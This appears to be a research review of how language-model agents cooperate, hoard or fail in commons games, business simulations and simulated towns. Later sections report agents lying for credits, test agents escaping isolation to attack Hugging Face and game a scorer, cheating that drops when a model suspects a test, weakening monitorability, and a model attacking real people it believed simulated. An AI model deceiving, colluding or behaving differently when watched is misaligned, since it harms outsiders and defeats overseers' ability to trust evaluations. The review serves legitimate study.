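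| Model | Months survived without hint | Tons per player without hint | Tons per player with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119.4 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20.0 | 120.0 |

Without the hint about the catch limit, GPT-4o-mini divided the whole lake equally in the first month, which was fair but left nothing for the second. GPT-4o caught only about 6 tons a month. With the hint, GPT-4o-mini took less and GPT-4o took more. A model that valued a full lake for its own sake would have had no reason to fish more after learning the limit, so it seems more likely that GPT-4o held back because it was unsure where the limit was. The limit can be calculated from the rules, but a careful player might also leave a margin for other players' mistakes.

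The hint may have worked only because it gave the models a number. Stating a false limit, such as 7 tons, while leaving the rules unchanged would show whether they check it. But models don't always need to be given a number. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents first wrote down whether they shared the resource and had to compete for it. Each then took 10 tons without anyone proposing a limit.

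### After someone overfishes

A catch of ten tons is right for a full lake but too much for a depleted one. Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini player among four players running a stronger model. The GPT-4o-mini player typically depleted the lake by overfishing in the first month, then agreed to take less after the others objected. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo had both fished almost perfectly among their own copies. When GPT-4o-mini joined them, groups with four DeepSeek-V3 players always survived the twelve months, but groups with four GPT-4-turbo players lasted 3.7 months on average.

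If GPT-4o-mini takes 20 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on, the lake goes from 100 tons to 80, then 60, then 20, and runs out in the fourth month. GPT-4-turbo's groups collapsed at about that time, which is consistent with agreeing on 10 tons each and keeping to it, though the averages aren't enough to confirm this. DeepSeek's groups, however, must have cut their catches below 10 tons, which requires understanding how the fish regrow and not just knowing the usual answer.

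How the problem is described also affects the outcome. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish builds up and the players must remove it. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, yet nearly all the models kept the house habitable, including several that had emptied the lake. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed players discussing a cleaning rota, but saw no discussion of a rota in the lake version. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large numbers, which would look greedy at the lake but helpful in the house, where removing more rubbish benefits everyone.

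### Scarcity and the length of the game

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in a setting where a player can save energy without showing restraint. Four copies of a model act as electricity users who produce power by day and need more at night. Each can charge its own battery, add energy to a shared reserve, draw from the reserve or cut some of its demand. Each player is asked to keep its own supply going throughout the run and warned that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity. The players cannot communicate.

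Together, the four players needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, which regrows fastest when half full. When the reserve could replace that much, all three models kept it close to half full or above, which took no restraint because the players could take all they needed without harming it. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, they requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times that amount over the first twelve rounds, and the reserve fell below half full by rounds 5 to 7. To keep it half full, the four players needed to give up a combined total of less than 2 kilowatt-hours a round.

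Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how selfish players would act depending on how much they cared about the future. When each round counts 95 per cent as much as the one before it, selfish players preserve the reserve. At 90 per cent, they deplete it slightly more than the models did. The researchers therefore describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers.

But a patient player who expects the game to end soon would do the same. A weight of 90 per cent fits a player who thinks the run has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and so expects about ten rounds. The runs lasted 24 rounds, but the prompt left this out. If the models still drained the reserve after learning that they had 24 rounds, or 240, impatience or poor planning would explain it better than a reasonable guess about the ending.

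### When restraint leads to starvation

Players face even more uncertainty when they do not know how their actions determine their payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did not tell players this. Players chose how much effort to put into fishing and had to learn from the results. They could punish one another, see how well others were doing and vote on a group norm. Each player also had to consume a fixed amount every round, and starved if its wealth fell below zero. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapsed or a player starved.

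Some players started with an altruistic norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". When the fish population grew quickly, groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds whichever norm they started with, while DeepSeek-R1's groups often reached 50. Smaller models tended to survive longer with the selfish norm, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

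Simple coded players showed a similar reversal. Altruistic players lasted longer when fish grew slowly, but selfish players did better when fish grew quickly. Taking little from a commons is therefore not always cooperative, or even safe.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the results for Claude and GPT-4o to a conservative or altruistic bias. The starting norm made little difference to either model, and GPT-4o hardly changed its effort targets, so its behaviour resembles a default. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its targets early and cautiously raised them after round 40. Fishing lightly is sensible at the start, when players don't know how much fishing the lake can sustain, because a poor catch does less lasting damage than a collapse. It becomes harder to justify as a player's wealth runs down. Telling some groups the payoff rule would help identify the cause, because it would remove the uncertainty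 but not any bias. Counting starvation and collapse separately would also help, since the study's survival measure doesn't distinguish eating too little from fishing too much.

### One greedy member

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put four agents in GovSim and made one uncooperative. Before each run, their software wrote several plans for carrying out a strategy such as greed, deception, threats or panic buying. It chose the plan that scored best for profit, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and fit with the strategy, then revised it every month as the conversation developed. The table shows the average number of months, out of twelve, that the resource survived.

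| Model | All cooperative | One uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that cooperative groups always sustained the stock for twelve rounds, while uncooperative behaviour could cause collapse within one to seven rounds. However, only the two OpenAI models' cooperative groups always lasted twelve rounds. The figures of one to seven rounds are averages, and GPT-5-mini's groups survived a fifth of their runs even with an uncooperative member.

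Even the perfect groups may have taken less than they could. They collected 120 tons per player, or 10 a month, but four players can each take 12 a month without shrinking a full lake. Ten is the limit for the usual five players, so these models may have repeated a familiar figure.

Noticing greed was probably easier for the group than responding to it. In standard GovSim, everyone sees each player's catch after the harvest, so polite talk cannot hide overfishing for long. In the tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the lake collapsed fastest with agents that moved first to claim a large share and with greedy agents, which often covered their overfishing with cooperative language. It lasted longer with agents that relied on false promises. That order probably reflects how quickly each kind of agent took fish, so it is weak evidence of how well the others detected them.

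The other players could respond to a greedy player only by talking or changing their own catches, since they could not fine or exclude anyone. If one player takes 26 tons a month, the other three can keep the lake full by taking 8 each, but this rewards the greedy player. They can also refuse to cut their catches and let the lake collapse. A sensible player might choose either, but only the first counts as a success when the measure is survival time. The early collapses therefore reflect the missing sanctions as well as the models' judgement.

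Talking can reduce overfishing when the overfishing is a mistake, as it was for GPT-4o-mini. Piatti and colleagues describe a run in which talking also worked on a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, but such newcomers still lowered GPT-4o's survival rate from 53 to 33 per cent. To separate noticing overfishing from responding to it, an experimenter could ask each member every month who had taken too much, and give only some groups the power to fine members.

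### Saving without investing

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts a board game in which only a player's final holdings count. Each turn, players trade resources, run converters that turn some resources into others, and bid for colonies and technologies that help them later. In one game that the paper presents as typical, the agent conserved resources and kept a balanced stock every turn. It bought too few productive assets early and ended with little capacity to score.

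Whether an investment is worthwhile depends on how much of the game is left. An asset that costs 6 units and adds 2 every turn makes a profit over four or more turns but loses money over two. A good planner would buy it early in the game and turn it down late, whereas an agent with a habit of saving would turn it down both times. The researchers did not vary the length of the game, but doing so would be a simple way to distinguish planning from habit.

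GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest when each model played copies of itself, so better planning probably helps. Feng and colleagues do not report how often agents underinvested, so it is unclear whether some models did so more than others.

The agents were not always frugal. GPT-4o-mini gave resources worth 3 units for one Ship, the auction currency, which had a listed value of 1. That could make sense if the agent later used the Ship to buy a valuable asset. A coded player that estimated what each asset would produce over the remaining turns could show how much a Ship was worth and when holding back stopped being prudent.

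### Running out of money by waiting

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. In this benchmark, EnterpriseArena, the company starts with $15 million and fails if its cash falls below zero. Each month the model can look up information and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for new capital, or pass. New capital takes one to six months to arrive.

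| Player | Runs survived (%) | Actions that were passes (%) | Money raised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 100 | 2.3 | 207.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 58.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 82.9 | 61.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 69.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 94.8 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 99.1 | 1.7 |

Han and colleagues report that only 16 per cent of model runs survived. That figure seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, since it matches the average for the other ten models. Including Gemini raises the average to 19 per cent, still far below the experts' 100 per cent.

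The experts were the conservative ones in that they saved, building up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months, before conditions worsened. Most of the failed companies ran out of money between months 40 and 60. There was more than one sound way to prepare, since the published average and spread imply that one expert borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing.

GPT-5.4 looked into the company's position in the first month, then did almost nothing until the cash ran out, after 43 months on average. Risk aversion, which some models showed in gambles, does not explain this well, because waiting left the company more exposed. But in a 24-month game, the same inaction would usually have looked prudent. Comparing a 24-month game with the full one would show whether the game's length affects the model's behavior at all.

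Lack of general ability is also a poor explanation. Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived one. The larger model made many forecasts but never closed the books, and it requested money in 5.2 per cent of its actions, against 13.5 per cent for the smaller model. Five runs per model are too few to rank them reliably, but here a tendency to act seems to have mattered more than size.

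A real finance chief might have a good reason not to raise capital, since selling new shares reduces the existing owners' stake. EnterpriseArena's score counts the cash raised in full and subtracts nothing for the owners' reduced stake. Leftover cash made up about 90 per cent of the experts' average score of $152.2 million, so the score is a poor measure of how well they grew the business. Survival is a fairer comparison. Testing a program that asked for money whenever cash fell below two years' spending would show how much planning survival requires. If such a simple rule worked, the models' failures would seem to come more from passivity than from the difficulty of the task.

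### Bidding against oneself

In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) did include coded players, and told the models to play optimally to maximise their expected score. In this auction and bluffing game, four players collect sets of animal cards. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so unspent money is worth nothing at the end. The first column below shows the average bid divided by the value of a complete set of the animal being bid on.

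| Player | Size of bids | Bids raising its own leading bid (%) | Points per coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 21.7 | 1.77 |
| TrackerAgent (coded) | 1.14 | 58.7 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 6.8 | 1.46 |
| SetRaceAgent (coded) | 0.83 | 67.0 | 1.46 |
| EconomyAgent (coded) | 0.67 | 59.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.44 | 74.6 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.03 | 75.4 | 0.70 |
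| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.52 | 78.5 | 0.23 |

In one auction, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. The paper lists such spirals among the failures that the coded players avoided, but those players also raised their own leading bids most of the time. Müller and Müller accept that the rate of these raises alone doesn't show whether they were mistakes or deliberate. A player might raise its own bid deliberately because the auctioneer can keep a card by paying the leading bidder the amount of the bid, so a higher bid makes keeping it more expensive.

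Bidding more money than one has is a clearer error, because the game then reveals the player's wealth and restarts the auction. The coded players and Gemini 3 Flash never did this, while the other models did so in up to 1.2 per cent of auctions. Some of these errors may be failures to keep track of money, since the models had to read their figures from text, while the coded players had exact figures. The models were also inexpensive and ran at low reasoning effort.

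Spending little did not guarantee success. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both made small bids, but Flash-Lite earned twice as many points per coin. EconomyAgent, which limits its spending to a share of its money each turn, was the weakest of the three coded players.

When a model spends is better evidence of planning than how much it spends in total. Gemini 3 Flash's bids rose from 0.26 times a set's value early in the game to 2.49 times late in the game, and TrackerAgent's rose from 0.06 to 1.92. Both saved coins while they could still be useful and spent them before they became worthless. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite bid about twice a set's value throughout, which looks like overspending by default. Counting leftover coins towards the score would test this further, since a strategic player should then bid less at the end.

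A single label such as "conservative" fits DeepSeek's V3 models poorly. V3 took almost exactly the sustainable catch in GovSim. V3.1 raised little money in EnterpriseArena and ran out of cash in every run. V3.2 bid 850 in Cattle Trade with no rival bidder.

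## Simulated societies and conduct outside the laboratory game

In a simulated society, models choose their own projects, and the results affect them for days. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which Emergence AI published in May 2026, describes five virtual towns of ten agents each that ran for 15 days under the same rules. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. This setup is closer than a ten-round game to how companies might leave agents running, but the reasons for an agent's actions are much harder to identify.

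### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules most fully. Each agent has a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, a lasting memory and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, publishing and voting. Its energy runs down constantly, and it dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. The tool descriptions call punching, stealing and arson illegal or criminal, but the software lets agents do them. A new law needs the support of 70 per cent of the agents.

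| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The peaceful towns survived no more often than the violent ones. Claude's peaceful town and Gemini's violent one both survived, while Grok's violent town died out within four days and GPT-5-mini's peaceful one within seven.

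GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but this is weak evidence of restraint because they did so little overall. They cast no votes and failed to take the steps that would have kept them alive, although the prompt warned them in capital letters that they would die without energy. Their violation rate per action was 0.4 per cent, the same as the Grok agents' rate in the mixed town. They failed in a similar way to the models that ran a lending company and passed month after month until the cash was gone.

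Claude's agents made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98 per cent of them in favour. Emergence AI interprets this as rubber-stamping, and the prompt had told agents not to vote for everything. But proposals received an average of 5.7 votes and passed automatically once six agents besides the author supported them, so voting may often have closed before any opponents reached the town hall.

Claude's ten agents also told the most confirmed lies, 18 in total. Typically, an agent with unspent credits said it had none and would shut down unless someone sent it one. All ten agents lived for the full 15 days, so they told 0.12 lies per agent per day. Grok's agents told four lies over at most 40 agent-days, a rate of at least 0.10. The counts are rough, since a lie told to five agents counted as five. Still, a general concern for the other agents should have prevented these lies as well as the thefts,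 so Claude's conduct looks more like obedience to a rule against using the tools marked as criminal.

### Claude in other company

Two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, lived in the mixed town. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft there, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The company calls this normative drift.

The record behind the claim contains only three offences in the two agents' 8,168 actions, all by Kade against Flora, an agent running on Gemini. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

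Retaliation explains this at least as well as a learned norm. In Affonso's games, the same Claude model usually returned cooperation and almost never cooperated after a defection. An agent with that rule would commit no crimes among peaceful copies of itself and a few among arsonists, without any change in its disposition. If Claude follows this rule, its trained restraint depends on how others treat it, and a town of only Claude agents would not reveal that. Mixed groups in the collective-risk game similarly revealed that Qwen skipped the last payment. An experimenter could test the two explanations by putting a Claude agent in a violent town where nobody harms it. An agent that had absorbed the town's norms would start to harm bystanders, while one that only retaliates would not.

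Grok changed far more than Claude. Violations fell from 4.6 per cent of its agents' actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to more law-abiding neighbours, but Grok held only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and some roles encouraged violations. The conflict mediator's instructions, for example, recommended "physical confrontations", and a Gemini agent held that role in the mixed town. Model and role both seem to matter. The three Gemini agents there, in different roles, had violation rates of 0.6, 3.1 and 7.8 per cent. Rotating the models through the roles would show how much of Grok's improvement came from its neighbours.

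Several other features of the study limit what it shows about training. Emergence AI ran each town several times but published figures from one run of each, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the totals vary. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents. They found that results varied widely between runs with identical rules, and that one agent, prompted by its role, committed most of the crimes.

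The definition of a crime is also loose. The company reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237. That breakdown includes Kade's threat, although the official measure covers only punches, thefts and arson. The models also came from different tiers, since Sonnet is a mid-range Claude model and the other three came from their developers' cheaper lines. Grok also ran without reasoning. Greater ability, as well as different training in values, could therefore help explain why Claude's town was peaceful.

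### When thinking costs energy

A smaller simulation makes the link between goals and cooperation easier to see. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five small open models together for 30 rounds and charged them for every fragment of text they produced. A model with S billion parameters that writes T fragments pays

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy. A thousand fragments therefore cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering an exam question correctly, depending on its difficulty, and split the reward if several answer the same one. An agent with no energy switches off until another agent donates some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of the group. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result under the own-energy goal, then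 under the group goal.

| Model | Rounds active | Energy earned per unit spent | Donations (% of actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0, 23.8 | 1.39, 0.71 | 0, 29 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0, 30.0 | 1.13, 0.91 | 0, 3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0, 28.8 | 1.42, 0.86 | 0, 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0, 19.2 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0, 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2, 10.4 | 0.38, 0.36 | 0, 0 |

Whether these models helped one another at all depended on one sentence in the prompt, so their generosity was not a fixed default. It was not good strategy either, because almost all the donations went to the two larger models, which earned back less than half of what they spent. Each 100 units that Qwen3.5-9B received and used left the group about 64 units poorer, and the donor also gave up a turn it could have used to earn. A group maximizing its total would have left the larger models switched off. But the prompt also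 stressed staying active, so the agents may have seen reviving a member as part of the job.

Hansen and colleagues then made all models spend the same amount of energy per fragment. No model ran out of energy and none donated, even under the group goal. When they halved the number of questions on offer, donations stayed at roughly the same level under the group goal and at zero under the own-energy goal. Donating thus depended on having a shared goal and a member to revive, and hardly at all on how scarce the work was.

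The researchers also let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in total, under the own-energy goal. This rarity is limited evidence of goodwill, because an agent that wants energy for itself gains nothing from a rival's loss and uses up its turn causing it. Results differed sharply between the two goals, but with five runs per condition and such small models, the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

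### Trade under pressure

Scarcity is the main variable in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026). The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade, rest or attack. Each had to eat a fixed amount of food every turn or die. Pasichnyk raised that amount from 2 to 7 units while keeping the food supply constant.

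| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn | Attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 0.18 | 76 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 19 | 1 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure. The total number of trades does peak there, but mostly because the harshest game ended after 20 turns. Trades made up about 4 per cent of all actions in that game and under 2 per cent in the first of the easiest games. Cooperation may therefore have kept rising with scarcity while the agents were alive. In an earlier set of runs with even higher food needs, games lasted only 5 to 12 turns, and there was no trade at the most extreme setting. The peak at 5 units is also based on a single run.

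The agents traded more under scarcity, as strategic cooperation predicts, since an exchange is worth more to an agent that is about to starve. But attacks still outnumbered trades at every level, and at most four of the sixteen agents survived. The Claude town was far more peaceful. One difference is that attacking was an ordinary move in this game, and no description called it a crime. The two Claude models are also far apart in age, so only a run of Emergence World without the criminal labels would show how much of the newer model's restraint depends on those labels.

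In another run, agents needed little food and competed to reproduce instead. There were no attacks, and 12 agents were alive at the end. But this version also had a smaller map, fewer turns and a new way to communicate, so the change of incentive may not be what stopped the fighting.

### Agents that gave up their own chance

Agents have also helped one another outside studies of cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to give the others information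 about how the test was scored.

This looks like terminal cooperation, because an agent whose run has ended can't collect a favour in return. How much the agents gave up is less certain. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Others had improperly seen their task's answer and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it, and METR notes that agents in this position sometimes volunteered for the risky experiments. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses almost nothing by helping. It would be informative to compare how often agents volunteered when they had a good chance of passing and when they had none. METR's analysis covered only agents that had joined the message board, so it can't show how common such help was among all the agents in the test.

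Social pressure also played a part. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one of METR's cases, in which an agent doubted that an experiment was worth the rest of its run until others persuaded it. i24NEWS also gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University: training that makes models agreeable, the many examples of solidarity in human writing, and training that rewards a group of agents for a joint result.

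Rubin presents these as hypotheses, but they lead to different predictions. If agreeableness is the cause, sacrifices should become more common as other agents press harder for them. If group rewards are the cause, sacrifices should depend on how much the group stands to gain. An experimenter could vary pressure and benefit separately, for example by having agents plead for a useless experiment and mention a valuable one only once. The influence of examples from human writing is harder to test for, because people sacrifice themselves both under pressure and to benefit the group.

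Whatever its source, this cooperation was part of a scheme to cheat on a test, and it harmed a company outside the group. A high rate of cooperation among agents does not guarantee that they will treat others well.

### Cooperating in front of an examiner

A model that suspects it is being tested may have a reason to behave well beyond the game's payoffs. If it expects developers to read the transcript, even its conduct in the last round can have consequences, because they will judge it afterwards. Cooperation that looks valued for its own sake could then be a strategy for gaining reward or avoiding punishment from the developers.

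Recent models are getting better at recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Models are also becoming harder to oversee. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

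The distinction between noticing a test and acting on that awareness is central to cheema's argument. During its audits, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

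In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they could cheat by taking a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results are tentative and come mainly from one task, but they suggest that sensitivity to being tested can appear between one release and the next.

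The difference of 27 points may also understate the effect, because the model could have suspected a test even without the added line. Suppose it did so in half of the runs without the line, and cheated in 7 per cent of that half. It must then have cheated in 61 per cent of the other half to reach 34 per cent overall.

Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security test, and the UK institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad conduct as evidence even when a model says that it is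 in a simulation. Good conduct is weaker evidence when a model suspects a simulation, since the model may behave worse once it no longer does.

Emergence World did little to hide that it was a simulation. Its prompt told each agent that it was an AI in "an agent civilization" and named the model behind it. Emergence AI reports that one agent began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its public posts could influence them. Claude's agents may have been peaceful because they believed they were being observed, and Grok's may have fought because they believed the town was a game. Neither the company's account nor the paper measures whether such beliefs affected the agents' behavior.

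To find out whether suspecting a test changes how agents behave, an experiment would need a task that looks like ordinary work, such as sharing a limited computing budget with other agents. One group of agents would get the plain task, a second would also read that the task measures their conduct, and a third would read an irrelevant extra line. The experimenter would record how strongly each agent suspected a test and how much of the budget it left for the others, then compare the groups with logs of real agents doing similar work to see which comes closest to everyday conduct. The third group is necessary because even a harmless change of wording can change a model's behavior, as it did with Grok in the collective-risk game.
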